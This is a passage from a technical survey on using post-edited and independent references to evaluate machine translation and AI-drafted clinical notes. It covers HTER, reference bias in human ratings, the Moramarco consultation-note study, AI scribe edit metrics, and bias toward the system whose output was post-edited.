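Graham and colleagues had several complaints about the original experiment. One was that it used one weak and one strong system, which can exaggerate a correlation because any sensible measure can tell very bad output from very good. Snover and colleagues had partly answered this by reporting no significant difference when they used only one of the systems. The coaching of the editors is harder to excuse. They learned what TER counts and compared tricks for keeping its score down, and HTER then narrowly beat HBLEU on the references they wrote. Snover and colleagues admitted that this might put HBLEU at a disadvantage, but they still called HTER the better measure. In the 2016 experiment, where the editors were not coached, HTER had no such lead.

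Graham and colleagues also said that nobody had reported how far the original judges agreed, but the 2006 paper gives the figure as 0.478. They correctly inferred that agreement was low, and this low agreement limits how much the first experiment can prove.

In a set of English-to-Spanish translations from WMT's 2013 quality estimation contest, HTER correlated with human ratings at 0.678, one of the stronger results, but many translations with a perfect HTER of zero got poor ratings. One was an ungrammatical translation of "Maybe we're more 'Mexican' than I thought". The post-editor had left it unchanged, so its HTER was zero, but the raters gave it 43%.

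Another output with an HTER of zero also got 43%, but this time the raters had been misled. The source was "A straightforward man". The system wrote "Un hombre sencillo" (a simple man), while the reference had "Un hombre sincero" (a sincere man). Spanish has no exact equivalent of "straightforward", and either version is defensible. The raters never saw the English, so they could tell only that "simple" and "sincere" differ in meaning.

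To check whether this changes conclusions, Graham and colleagues ranked the 17 entries in the 2013 contest by how well each predicted HTER, and again by how well each predicted human ratings. The entry in fifth place under HTER came first under the ratings, and the entry in second place fell to seventh. Graham and colleagues called the divergence considerable and recommended direct assessment for future contests. The divergence matters for choosing a winner. But the same seven entries took the top seven places in both rankings, which correlate at about 0.91, so HTER would have been good enough to separate good entries from bad ones.

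The 2016 experiment has its own weakness, because the editors and raters worked from the same independent reference. If the source says "straightforward", the translation says "simple" and the reference says "sincere", an editor who follows the reference changes "simple" to "sincere", and a rater who follows it marks "simple" down. HTER and the rating then agree, though both penalize a fair translation. Shared references with such errors would make HTER look more accurate than it is. The size of this effect depends on whether a reference affects raters' judgements as much as it affects the scores of a word-counting metric.

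### Whether references sway human raters

Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, argued that human raters are biased by the reference translation they are shown. They took 100 Chinese-to-English machine outputs with four professional translations each and split 20 raters into four groups, one for each translation. The raters scored from 1 to 5 how much of the human translation's meaning the output expressed. Five more raters, who could read Chinese, judged the outputs against the source.

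The groups' average ratings for the same 100 outputs were 1.98, 2.34, 2.56 and 2.74. The output "But all this is beyond the control of you" averaged 3.4 in the group whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control", and 2.0 in the group whose reference was "However, you cannot choose yourself". Raters who shared a reference agreed slightly more (kappa 0.197) than raters with different references (0.163) or raters who used the source (0.190). Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. Fomicheva and Specia chose sentences whose METEOR scores varied most from one reference to another, so these results are close to the worst case.

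Graham and colleagues objected that the confidence intervals around the kappas came from an unconventional method. They also ran a small check on Russian-to-English outputs. A bilingual editor made new post-edits, working from the source, and raters scored the outputs against them. Hardly any output scored well against its post-edit and badly against the independent reference.

In *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) reanalysed Fomicheva and Specia's data. Fomicheva and Specia had estimated their confidence intervals from samples that were too small and drawn without replacement, and had misjudged how much of the distribution an interval should cover. With these errors corrected, the intervals for raters with the same reference and raters with different references overlap. Comparing pairs of raters directly,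 Ma and colleagues found that agreement differed significantly in 13% of comparisons between same-reference and different-reference pairs, and in 12% of comparisons among same-reference pairs. The agreement figures therefore give no evidence of reference bias.

Their treatment of the average ratings is less convincing. They pointed out that individual raters in one group, using the same reference, had averages up to 0.97 apart, more than the 0.76 between the highest and lowest groups. But the average of five raters should vary much less than one rater's. The ranges that Ma and colleagues give imply a standard deviation of about 0.33 between raters with the same reference, so the averages of four groups of five would typically fall within about 0.3 of each other by chance. The actual spread was 0.76, so by this rough estimate the references did affect the ratings. Some of that effect may be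 legitimate, since the raters had to compare the output with the human translation, and a loose translation does differ in meaning.

Ma and colleagues then ran a new experiment with at least 15 crowd ratings for each output. Professional translators who saw only the source and the output made the post-edits. Ratings against the independent reference correlated with ratings against the post-edit at 0.885 for the 100 Chinese-to-English outputs and at 0.854 for 70 English-to-Spanish ones. BLEU, computed with the independent reference, correlated with the post-edit ratings at only 0.399 and 0.588. Each set had one output that was rated well against its post-edit and badly against the independent reference. In the Chinese set the cause was an error in the reference, and in the Spanish set it was again the "straightforward man" example.

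This is good evidence that differences in wording affect human ratings far less than they affect BLEU, but it doesn't rule out the effect Fomicheva and Specia saw in the group averages. Ma and colleagues standardized each rater's scores, which would remove a general drop in the ratings caused by a loosely worded reference. Their test can detect when references unfairly lower the ratings of some outputs relative to others, but not when they lower ratings across a whole test set.

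A careful rater can still misjudge a translation if the reference resolves an ambiguity in the source. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) gives the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected." In a language that has to specify whose proposal it was, the reference might make it Mohan's. A rater who sees that reference but not the source will mark down a translation that makes it Ravi's, though the English allows either reading equally well.

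Many evaluators stopped using references for human ratings. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) had raters compare outputs with the source to avoid reference bias. WMT's German-to-English contest in 2019 still showed raters a reference, and *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) raised the possibility that a second human translation had lost points for differing from that reference. Raters may not always need the source, though. *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025) found that raters who saw context but not the source text reached results comparable to those of bilingual raters.

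### What replaced HTER

WMT's quality estimation contest added direct assessment in 2020 (Specia, Blain and colleagues, 2020, *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Quality Estimation*). For the new data, professional translators rated outputs of neural systems against the source, and other translators post-edited the same outputs without seeing the ratings. This removes the shared reference that may have made HTER look better in 2016. *MLQE-PE* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports how the ratings compare with the post-editing scores in ten language pairs.

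For single sentences, the correlation between HTER and the ratings ranged from −0.76 for Romanian to English to −0.14 for English to Japanese. The average magnitude was 0.46, compared with 0.64 in the 2016 experiment. The language-pair averages of HTER and the ratings still correlated strongly, at about −0.90 across the ten pairs, so HTER was much better at distinguishing strong systems from weak ones than good sentences from bad ones.

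HTER's weak correlation with human ratings is partly due to the ratings themselves. Nearly all the English-to-German outputs got high ratings, and so little variation limits how strongly anything can correlate with them. For English to German and English to Chinese, Specia and colleagues found that the best entries predicted HTER better than they predicted the ratings, and suggested this skew as a reason.

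Two examples from Fomicheva and colleagues show a more basic problem, that HTER can disagree with raters about how good a translation is. In the first, an English sentence described a man in a cage rubbing "rusted bars", and the Chinese output translated "bars" as a pub. Correcting this took few edits, so HTER was only 0.33, but the raters gave the sentence 33 out of 100. In the second, a system translated a sentence about two fighters rather literally but correctly, and the raters gave it 73. The editor rewrote it for style, so HTER was 1.00, as bad as if every word had been wrong.

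In MQM and ESA, annotators check the translation against the source and grade how serious each error is, so the scores don't depend on how an editor chose to rewrite the text. *Scaling up CometKiwi* (2023), which describes an entry in that year's quality estimation contest, shows how far the use of HTER had already declined. The organizers judged sentence scores against DA and MQM, and used post-edits only to label individual words in two language pairs.

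*Beyond Prompts* (2026), a paper on using language models as translation judges, calls MQM and ESA the de facto gold standards of WMT's campaigns. For its 2026 metrics contest, WMT offers developers human scores going back to 2008. These are rankings up to 2015 and DA, MQM and ESA scores after that, with no HTER scores. WMT evaluates the metrics in the 2026 contest against contrastive ESA, in which an annotator sees three systems' translations of the same text side by side.

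Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested this design on English-to-Japanese translations. Showing three translations at a time cut the average annotation time per segment, which could be a whole paragraph, from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. Two annotators' scores for the same translation differed by 17 points on average, down from 20 when they saw one translation at a time. Zouhar and colleagues found almost no bias from showing translations next to each other, such as bias against those that resemble their neighbors, though a stronger translation on the same screen lowered the others' scores very slightly.

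The speed of human evaluation matters at WMT's current size. *In the Blind* (2026) reports 102,060 scored items and 561,481 marked errors in the 2026 human evaluation, which covered 48 systems. Post-editing these items would take between 5,100 and 11,900 hours at the 3 to 7 minutes per sentence that HTER took in 2006, and many of the items are longer than a sentence. Scoring them takes about 1,500 hours at 53.7 seconds each.

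The newer methods are still noisy. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), two rounds of human error annotation on the same translations overlapped with an F1 score of at most 0.51, where 1 means they marked exactly the same words. A gap of 17 points between two annotators is also large compared with the differences between good systems. With three translations on screen, the two best systems in the Japanese test averaged 83.2 and 82.6, so ranking them requires many segments and more than one annotator.

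## Clinical notes scored against three kinds of reference

A translation and its reference should have the same meaning, so most harmless differences between them are in wording. Medical notes also differ in which facts they include. After listening to the same patient, one good doctor may record everything and another only what bears on the diagnosis. A metric that compares a machine's note with one doctor's note may penalize the machine for both its phrasing and its choice of facts.

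Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, scored the same notes against three kinds of reference, one of them post-edited.

### Five doctors and 1,425 edited notes

The consultations were staged, because real ones are confidential. Babylon, a British telehealth company, recorded them for the public dataset *PriMock57* (Papadopoulos Korfiatis, Sarac and colleagues, 2022). Seven clinicians saw 57 people who played patients from case cards, for about nine minutes each, and wrote a note after each consultation as they would at work. The notes are in clinical shorthand. One begins "3/7 hx of diarrhea", meaning that the patient has had diarrhea for three days.

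Moramarco and colleagues transcribed the recordings with speech recognition and gave the transcripts to ten versions of BART, a language model they had trained on 130,000 real consultations. Each version drafted the part of the note that covers what the patient reports. The versions differed in their training data and filtering so that they would make different mistakes.

Five practising GPs then each listened to the recordings of all 57 consultations, jotted down notes, and corrected five texts per consultation until each text was accurate and relevant. Four of the texts came from the models, and the fifth was the consulting doctor's own note, which Moramarco and colleagues included without telling the GPs. This produced 1,425 edited notes, and the software timed every correction. The GPs also copied the faults they found from the editing window into two lists, one for incorrect statements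 and one for omissions. The work took each GP about 30 hours.

The machine drafts took 136 seconds to correct on average, compared with 97 for the doctors' notes. The GPs found 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions in a typical machine draft, compared with 1.3 and 3.9 in a doctor's note.

This left three human-made texts that could serve as the reference. The consulting doctor's note is an independent reference, and the edited note is a targeted one. The third, the evaluator's note, is the list the GP jotted down while listening, before correcting anything.

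Moramarco and colleagues scored the notes with 18 metrics and compared the scores with editing time using Spearman's correlation, which is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks. The table shows six of the metrics, with signs set so that a positive number means the metric tended to give worse scores to notes that took longer to fix. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words between the note and the reference. Stanza+Snomed extracts medical concepts from each and compares the two sets.

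| Metric | Doctor's note | Edited note | Evaluator's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein distance | 0.547 | 0.780 | 0.453 |
| BERTScore | 0.497 | 0.688 | 0.340 |
| METEOR | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.203 |
| BLEU | 0.382 | 0.642 | 0.098 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.334 | 0.627 | 0.160 |
| Stanza+Snomed | 0.334 | 0.508 | 0.118 |

There are 24 sets of results, counting each of the seven versions of ROUGE separately. In all 24, scores are highest with the edited note and lowest with the evaluator's note. The averages are 0.59 for the edited note, 0.37 for the doctor's note and 0.14 for the evaluator's note.

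The number of sentences in a note, which can be counted without any reference, correlates with editing time at 0.413, presumably because a long note takes longer to read and fix. With the edited note as the reference, 22 of the 24 metrics beat that figure. With the doctor's note, only Levenshtein distance, BERTScore and METEOR do, and METEOR does so by just 0.002. With the evaluator's note, only Levenshtein distance does. Most automatic evaluations of generated notes had used ROUGE, but here sentence count predicted editing time better than ROUGE-1 scored against the doctor's note.

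Because the edited note is a modified version of the draft, Moramarco and colleagues took its high correlations to show that all the metrics depend heavily on surface form.

### When the reference and the yardstick come from one edit

That conclusion fits the D = E + V model, in which a targeted reference removes legitimate variation. But the three references also differ in ways other than wording, and some of those differences would change the correlations even for a metric that ignored wording.

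The biggest difference is that the edited note and the editing time come from the same edits, such as deleting a wrong sentence or typing a missing one. Levenshtein distance between the draft and the edited note roughly counts the GP's keystrokes. Keystrokes take time, so the distance and the editing time would correlate even if every change were pointless. If a GP dislikes shorthand and changes each "hx" to "history of", the draft looks worse on both measures although it contained no error.

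Snover and colleagues did not have this problem when they tested HTER, because the judges who rated the translations were not the people who edited them.

Some of the detailed results look like what a keystroke count would produce. Word error rate, like TER, divides the edits by the reference's length. It reaches 0.629 with the edited note, well below the 0.780 for Levenshtein distance, which Moramarco and colleagues describe as a plain count. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share, and has recall and precision versions. Recall against the edited note is the share of the finished text that the draft already contained, so it falls with every phrase the GP had to type. Precision falls with every phrase the GP had to delete, which is quicker than typing. Recall rises from 0.409 with the doctor's note to 0.614 with the edited one, while precision rises only from 0.348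 to 0.471.

The GPs' disagreements give a rough way to test whether some of the 0.780 is built in. Moramarco and colleagues ranked the notes by each GP's editing times and found that the rankings agreed with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.542, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. By the square-root rule that gave a ceiling for HTER's correlation with a single judge, a measure that captured only what the GPs' times have in common would correlate with one GP's times at about √0.542, or 0.74. Levenshtein distance does better than that, so it must also reflect some of the individual GP's habits. This assumes that the edited-note results use each GP's own times, as Moramarco and colleagues imply when they say that averaging over the five GPs favored the doctor's note. If they averaged the times for every reference, the ceiling would be about 0.92 and the argument would fail.

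The evaluator's note has a different weakness. Moramarco and colleagues point out that it is a list of the most important points, was never meant to replace a proper note, and sometimes contains more than a proper note would. A draft in full clinical form will share few word sequences with such a list, however accurate it is, which may be why BLEU drops to 0.098. Levenshtein distance does better, at 0.453, but that may be because the distance between a long text and a short list depends mostly on the length of the long text. The number of sentences alone reaches 0.413.

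The evaluator's note is still useful evidence. The GP who did the editing also wrote this note and had it on screen while editing, so it should reflect that GP's opinion of what matters at least as well as another doctor's note does. Yet it gave the lowest correlation with every metric. A shared author therefore isn't enough to produce a high correlation, which supports the explanation based on surface form.

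The results for the evaluator's note and the doctor's note also differ in noise. If averaging over five GPs applied only to the doctor's note, it would have raised those correlations by about a quarter, according to the usual formula for the reliability of averages. The same increase would take Levenshtein distance with the evaluator's note from 0.453 to about 0.57, slightly above its result with the doctor's note. ROUGE-1 would rise only from 0.160 to 0.20, so noise can't explain the gap for that metric.

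The doctor's note was also one of the five texts being scored, so a metric that uses it as the reference gives one text in five a perfect score. Because those notes took 40 seconds less to fix, their perfect scores push the correlation up. Suppose the averaged editing times had a standard deviation of 60 seconds (an invented but plausible figure). Then a metric that only detected whether a text was the doctor's own note would have a Pearson correlation of 0.27 with editing time. If only real drafts were scored, the doctor's note might be a much worse reference than the table suggests.

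One result suggests that these self-comparisons were included. Moramarco and colleagues also report each metric's correlation when it takes the best score over the three references. The best match for a machine draft is nearly always its own edited version, but for the doctor's note it is the identical copy, which gives a perfect score however much the GPs changed. ROUGE-1's correlation with editing time is 0.627 with the edited note alone and 0.550 with the best of the three. One would expect such a drop if a fifth of the texts got perfect scores regardless of how much the GPs edited them.

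The choice of facts matters too. Stanza+Snomed maps phrases to entries in a medical dictionary and compares the entries, so its correlation should change little if the references differ only in wording. But the correlation rises from 0.334 to 0.508 when the edited note replaces the consulting doctor's note as the reference. Part of the rise may come from phrases that the metric recognizes in one wording but not in another. The rest probably comes from content, because the edited note contains the facts this GP wanted rather than those the consulting doctor wanted.

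The gap between the ROUGE-1 scores of 0.334 and 0.627 reflects at least three things: the wording of the draft, one GP's opinion of what belongs in a note, and the shared act of editing. The inference about surface form is plausible, but these figures don't show how much of the gap surface form explains.

### What the published data can settle

The pattern doesn't depend on ranks. In the appendix, Moramarco and colleagues give Pearson correlations using the doctor's, edited and evaluator's notes as references. In that order, they are 0.503, 0.772 and 0.472 for Levenshtein distance, 0.413, 0.646 and 0.325 for BERTScore, and 0.374, 0.583 and 0.156 for ROUGE-1. The edited note is no longer best for every metric, since the correlation for SkipThoughts, an embedding metric, falls slightly from 0.323 with the doctor's note to 0.301 with the edited note.

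Every metric correlates more strongly with error counts than with editing time, which Moramarco and colleagues attribute to noise and personal style in the timings. But they report the correlations with error counts only for the average or the best score over the three references, which doesn't show how a metric would do with the doctor's note alone. ROUGE-1, for example, correlates with the total number of errors at 0.580 by the average and 0.704 by the best score. Separate figures for each reference wouldn't be fully independent of the editing, because the GPs copied the errors out of the editing window. Total errors and editing time correlate at 0.829.

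The GPs also disagreed about what counts as an error. Their agreement on the number of omissions was 0.374, and for one pair of GPs it was −0.024, which is no agreement. In one case, three of the five GPs marked statements in a doctor's note as incorrect, such as that the patient doesn't check blood sugar at home. A senior clinician listened to the recording and found that the patient hadn't said this but that the doctor had reasonably inferred it. The three GPs' view would have affected their edited notes, error counts and editing times.

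Babylon's *PriMock57* release includes the human evaluation data along with the recordings, transcripts and notes. That should make it possible to separate the explanations without hiring another doctor, because five GPs edited every text and each GP edited five texts per consultation. Take GP A's editing time on draft 1 as the yardstick and vary the reference:

| Reference used to score draft 1 | What it shares with GP A's time on draft 1 |
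|---|---|
| A's edit of draft 1 | The draft's wording, A's opinions and the editing act |
| B's edit of draft 1 | The draft's wording |
| A's edit of draft 2 | A's opinions about which facts belong |
| B's edit of draft 2 | None of these |

If surface form explains the advantage, B's edit of draft 1 should work nearly as well as A's. If A's personal habits explain it, A's edit of draft 2 should do well and B's edit of draft 1 should not. The test would require removing the doctor's note from the scored texts. On the simplest assumption, that Levenshtein distance tracks shared opinion and personal habits equally well, replacing A's edit with B's would reduce the correlation from 0.780 to about 0.780 × 0.542 = 0.42, which is hardly better than counting sentences.

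A cleaner experiment would also have a clinician who had not edited any of the drafts count the drafts' errors from the recording. A second clinician would reword each edited note without changing its facts, so that any drop in a metric's correlation with the error counts would be due to wording alone.

*Consultation Checklists* (Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest thing so far to an independent measure of note quality. One clinician listened to 20 real consultations and listed every fact that came up. This is slow. In a pilot, listing the 56 or so items from a ten-minute consultation took around an hour. Three other clinicians then used the lists to mark which items in a machine-written note were correct and which checklist items the note covered. The human judgement was the average of those two shares and involved no editing.

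| Metric | Reference: doctor's note | Reference: checklist |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.493 | 0.553 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.431 | 0.636 |
| BERTScore | 0.375 | 0.580 |
| Levenshtein distance | 0.003 | 0.284 |

Levenshtein distance had the highest correlation with editing time for all three references, but here it ranks last, and with the doctor's note as the reference it has no correlation with the judgements. It probably predicted editing time well because it resembles editing, not because it measures a note's accuracy well. Moramarco and colleagues had suspected this, since their yardsticks measure the work of fixing a note.

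The higher figures for the checklist need some care because the clinicians judged the notes by that same checklist. This is a milder version of the problem with the shared editing act, and Graham and colleagues' experiment had a similar weakness. The study also used only 20 notes, all from one model, and neither figure for Levenshtein distance differs significantly from zero.

### Clinicians' edits as a measure of AI scribes

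Hospitals now collect this kind of data every day. An AI scribe listens to a visit and drafts the note, and the doctor corrects and signs it. The difference between the draft and the signed note is easy to compute, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 use it to judge the software.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe. The vendor counted the words each physician added, deleted or replaced and divided the total by the length of the finished note, which is HTER without the shifts. Among the 960 notes with this figure, the median was 9.0%, and 14.9% of the notes had no edits.

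These are signed notes that go into a patient's record, so the reference is neither a list of jottings nor one of the texts being scored. But the edit still supplies both the reference and the measure of quality, so unless someone also checks the notes, there is nothing outside the edit to compare it with.

Taylor and colleagues had physicians rate 356 drafts for errors. The physicians found omissions in 18%, invented content in 11.5% and at least one potentially serious error in 5.3%. The specialties that edited more did not always give lower ratings. Ear, nose and throat doctors changed a median of 34.4% of the words, the most of any specialty, yet gave all 26 drafts they rated a perfect score. Family doctors changed 8.3% and gave some drafts less than half marks. Only three ear, nose and throat doctors took part, and the rated and edited notes came from different samples, so this comparison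 is only suggestive. Taylor and colleagues are now studying how well the vendor's figure tracks the physicians' ratings.

Personal editing habits are an obvious source of the mismatch. At Davis, the average share of words a physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), 84.5% of clinicians were moderate editors, whose changes removed 19 clinical terms on average. A group of 28 heavy editors removed 142, probably because they restructured whole drafts.

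The pilot for Moramarco's experiment had already shown this on a tiny scale. In *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing*, Moramarco, Savkov and colleagues (2021) timed three doctors on three consultations. One fixed only substantial problems and could finish a draft in 38 seconds. Another edited so thoroughly that correcting one draft took 4 minutes 30 seconds, longer than the 4 minutes 2 seconds spent writing a note from scratch. The third got so frustrated with a draft that they pasted in the note they had already written, which Snover and colleagues coached their editors not to do.

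Clinicians also add facts that the software had no access to. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 visits recorded by a commercial scribe and estimated that over 45% of the edited notes contained an addition that the model's input didn't support. A doctor may have seen a lab result or talked to a colleague after the recording stopped. The same thing may have happened in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, where doctors added a median of 50 words to each draft and deleted a median of zero. A long addition makes the draft score badly on any edit count, even if the draft reported the conversation perfectly.

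There is evidence that most edits concern substance. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, coded 713 edits in 200 notes from the University of California, Irvine. They found that 40.0% of the edits changed tests or orders, 30.3% changed symptoms, 11.6% changed terminology and 7.2% changed style or tone. However, a change of substance doesn't always mean that the draft was wrong. In one of their examples, a doctor changed "Cramping" to "Cramping at night". The share of purely verbal edits may also be higher than it looks, because the list of codes has no entry for plain rewording or reordering, even though clinicians often reorganized and condensed the drafts.

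Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* gave reasons for editing that have little to do with errors. Those who faced closer scrutiny over billing and legal liability put more effort into correcting drafts, restoring details and rewriting text to fit the norms of their specialty. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), edits made the text less certain more often than more certain, and the pattern varied with the software vendor and the specialty.

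Edits do not always improve the notes, either. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), primary care physicians reviewed notes from human clinicians and from AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot. They saw a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of cases. An independent panel compared the edited and unedited notes and found no significant improvement in the quality of care, such as the choice of diagnoses and treatment plans.

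Like post-editors of translations, clinicians miss errors. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a trial on 100 hospital admissions in which junior doctors changed a smaller share of AI-written summaries than of physician-written ones. Senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the summaries that had started with the AI. Edit distance therefore favored the less accurate summaries, probably because people trust polished text. The review *For the record* points out that omissions are especially easy to miss because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

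Edit counts don't even measure effort reliably. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), physicians changed only about 8.3% of the AI-drafted reports but didn't feel they had saved much time, because they still had to verify everything. Moramarco's timings include this reading and checking, which edit counts leave out.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) avoids the shared editing act by estimating the edits to AI-drafted replies to patients' messages instead of asking anyone to make them. A clinician writes a reply independently, and a language model checks which of its sentences match the AI's draft, which would have to be added, and which parts of the draft would have to be deleted. The score therefore doesn't depend on an editor's patience or typing speed. But, as with the doctor's note, the draft loses points for including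 different facts from the reference, even where two equally good clinicians would also have differed.

A mistake about what edits mean can affect how models are trained as well as how they are evaluated. Jeong and colleagues trained three language models on simulated clinician edits of hospital summaries, with facts taken from real doctors' summaries. One model, Qwen, improved from 0.253 to 0.380 on a metric that counts the medical concepts a summary shares with the doctor's version, while its score for factual accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a scale of 1 to 5. It had learned to add the kind of detail doctors add without having their information. When Jeong and colleagues first removed the edits that the patient's earlier records didn't support, the models kept most of the improvement and lost little or no accuracy.

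## Scoring several systems with one system's post-edit

The GPs in Moramarco's experiment corrected every draft, so each draft had its own targeted reference. A translation agency that compares its current system with a rival may have corrections for only one system's output. In the invented example of systems A and B, such a reference gave the worse system the higher score. Popović, Arčan and Lommel (2016), in *Potential and Limits of Using Post-edits as Reference Translations for MT Evaluation*, tested whether this happens with real systems.

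Four systems translated 653 news sentences from German into English and Spanish, and from English and Spanish into German. Two of the systems were statistical and assembled translations from phrases found in large collections of human translations. The other two were rule-based and relied on dictionaries and grammar rules that people had written. Professional translators post-edited every output and ranked the outputs for each sentence. Each sentence also had an independent reference.

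The table gives BLEU scores. The last column is Pearson's correlation between the four scores in each row and the systems' human ranking scores in the bottom row (higher is better). Bold marks each system's score on its own post-edit.

| Reference | Statistical 1 | Statistical 2 | Rule-based 1 | Rule-based 2 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-edit of Statistical 1 | **41.0** | 25.8 | 22.5 | 20.0 | −0.40 |
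| Post-edit of Statistical 2 | 27.8 | **35.4** | 21.2 | 19.7 | −0.99 |
| Post-edit of Rule-based 1 | 22.4 | 19.4 | **46.6** | 25.9 | 0.75 |
| Post-edit of Rule-based 2 | 21.7 | 19.4 | 28.8 | **41.3** | 0.77 |
| Independent reference | 12.7 | 11.4 | 12.0 | 10.6 | −0.15 |
| Human ranking | 57.6 | 47.6 | 69.3 | 67.4 | |

Every system ranks first when scored against its own post-edit. The translators rated Statistical 2 the worst system, but against its own post-edit it beats the next system by 7.6 points, and the resulting ranking is almost exactly the reverse of the human one. Scoring against the post-edit of the best system, Rule-based 1, ranks all four systems in the same order as the translators did. The correlation is still only 0.75 because the gaps between the systems' scores are wrong. The translators put the two rule-based systems 1.9 points apart, and BLEU puts them 20.7 points apart.

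A system scores higher the more closely the reference is related to its output. On average, a system scores 41.1 on its own post-edit, 27.1 on a post-edit of the other system of its type, 20.8 on a post-edit of a system of the other type, and 11.7 on the independent reference. When each system is scored on its own post-edit, the best and worst are 11.2 points apart. A system gains at least 14 points on average when the reference is its own post-edit rather than another system's, so in this group that advantage outweighed any difference in quality.

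The bold diagonal is effectively HBLEU, since it compares each output with its own correction. Its scores (46.6, 41.3, 41.0, 35.4) match the human order, with a correlation of 0.90. Popović and colleagues also scored the systems with a version of chrF, and its diagonal again gives the human order, with a correlation of 0.97.

With only four systems, though, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 in absolute value to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, so the 0.75 and the 0.90 could both be due to chance. A random ordering of four systems matches the human one 1 time in 24 on average, and the systems ranked second and third on the diagonal differ by only 0.3 BLEU. The evidence for the tilt is much stronger than for any single correlation, because without a tilt the same system should score highest in every row.

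The independent reference does poorly with BLEU. It ranks the systems correctly within each type but puts Statistical 1 above both rule-based systems, presumably because statistical systems learn their phrasing from human translations. With chrF the correlation is 0.93, although the four scores span only 2.6 points.

### Two correct translations can differ in a third of their words

Popović and colleagues also measured the edit distances between the references. Post-edits of two systems of the same type differed by about 35%, and post-edits of systems of different types by about 42%. The independent reference differed from every post-edit by about 70%. Apart from the editors' mistakes, all of these texts are correct, so in the model's terms these distances consist almost entirely of V.

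One German sentence about cars shows where the distance comes from. Statistical 1 wrote "There are also a few cars off the road", which the editor left unchanged. Rule-based 2 wrote "Also a few car lies in the ditch", which the editor changed to "A few cars are also lying in the ditch". The independent translator wrote "Also several cars ended up in a ditch". If the post-edit of Statistical 1 is the reference, Rule-based 2 loses points both for its grammar and for mentioning a ditch, though the independent translator mentioned one too.

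Popović and colleagues recommend using the post-edit of a high-quality system, preferably one from outside the comparison. Their table allows a rough test of this advice, because removing the corrected system from each row leaves three systems scored on the post-edit of a system outside the comparison. Those three rank correctly on the rule-based post-edits, but on each statistical post-edit the other statistical system scores above two better ones. In every case, the highest score goes to the system of the same type as the corrected one. This agrees with the translators only when the post-edit comes from the better type of system, so the quality of the corrected system may matter less than this experiment suggests.

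The results in the table are better for pairs of systems that are equally unrelated to the reference. Rule-based 1 ranks above Rule-based 2 with both statistical post-edits, and Statistical 1 ranks above Statistical 2 with both rule-based post-edits. All four comparisons match the human ranking. An agency that wants to compare two systems using one set of post-edits should therefore take them from a third system that resembles neither of the two, or resembles both equally.

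### Subtitles and old post-edits

Popović and colleagues ran a second experiment on film subtitles that one system had translated into Serbian and Slovenian from English and another from German. Researchers fluent in the languages post-edited and ranked the translations. The English-based system scored 38.6 in the ranking and the German-based one 21.1.

| Reference | BLEU, from English | BLEU, from German |
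|---|---|---|
| Post-edit of the English-based system | 47.7 | 23.9 |
| Post-edit of the German-based system | 24.4 | 45.5 |
| Independent reference | 24.8 | 17.2 |
| German-based post-edit plus independent reference | 35.9 | 47.9 |
| Both post-edits | 50.4 | 48.0 |

The winning system depends on which post-edit serves as the reference, and it wins by more than 20 points each time. Adding the independent reference to the German-based post-edit narrows the gap, but the wrong system still wins.

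Scoring against the independent reference puts the right system first here, but that reference isn't neutral either. The films were originally in English, so the German source text and the Serbian and Slovenian references are all human translations from English. The reference is 45% away from the English-based post-edit and about 56% away from the German-based one. Some of the English-based system's lead may come from sharing a source text with the reference.

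The bias can be useful to someone developing a single system. Popović and colleagues tuned each subtitle system, adjusting its settings to make its output score as well as possible on a set of references, and then tested it on 2,000 other sentences. In all four language pairs, tuning on the system's own post-edits gave a BLEU score 0.5 to 1.5 points higher than tuning on independent references. They call this experiment preliminary, but it supports the suggestion by Bojar and colleagues that developers post-edit a small sample from a baseline system.

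Keeping the old references becomes risky when the developer replaces the system. *StalePO* (2026) examined 24,220 English-to-Hindi segments with post-edits of an older neural system. The average TER between the post-edit and the old system's output was 0.426, compared with 0.517 between the post-edit and the output of GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The post-edit was closer to the old system's output in 55.3% of segments and closer to the newer model's in 23.7%, with ties in the rest.

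*StalePO* reports that metrics invert the quality ranking of the systems when post-edits of the old system's output serve as references. The old system's advantage therefore does not seem to come only from good output needing few edits. The bias remained even though the translators made more than four edits for every ten words, and the post-edits still kept traces of the old system's wording.

### Nine neural systems

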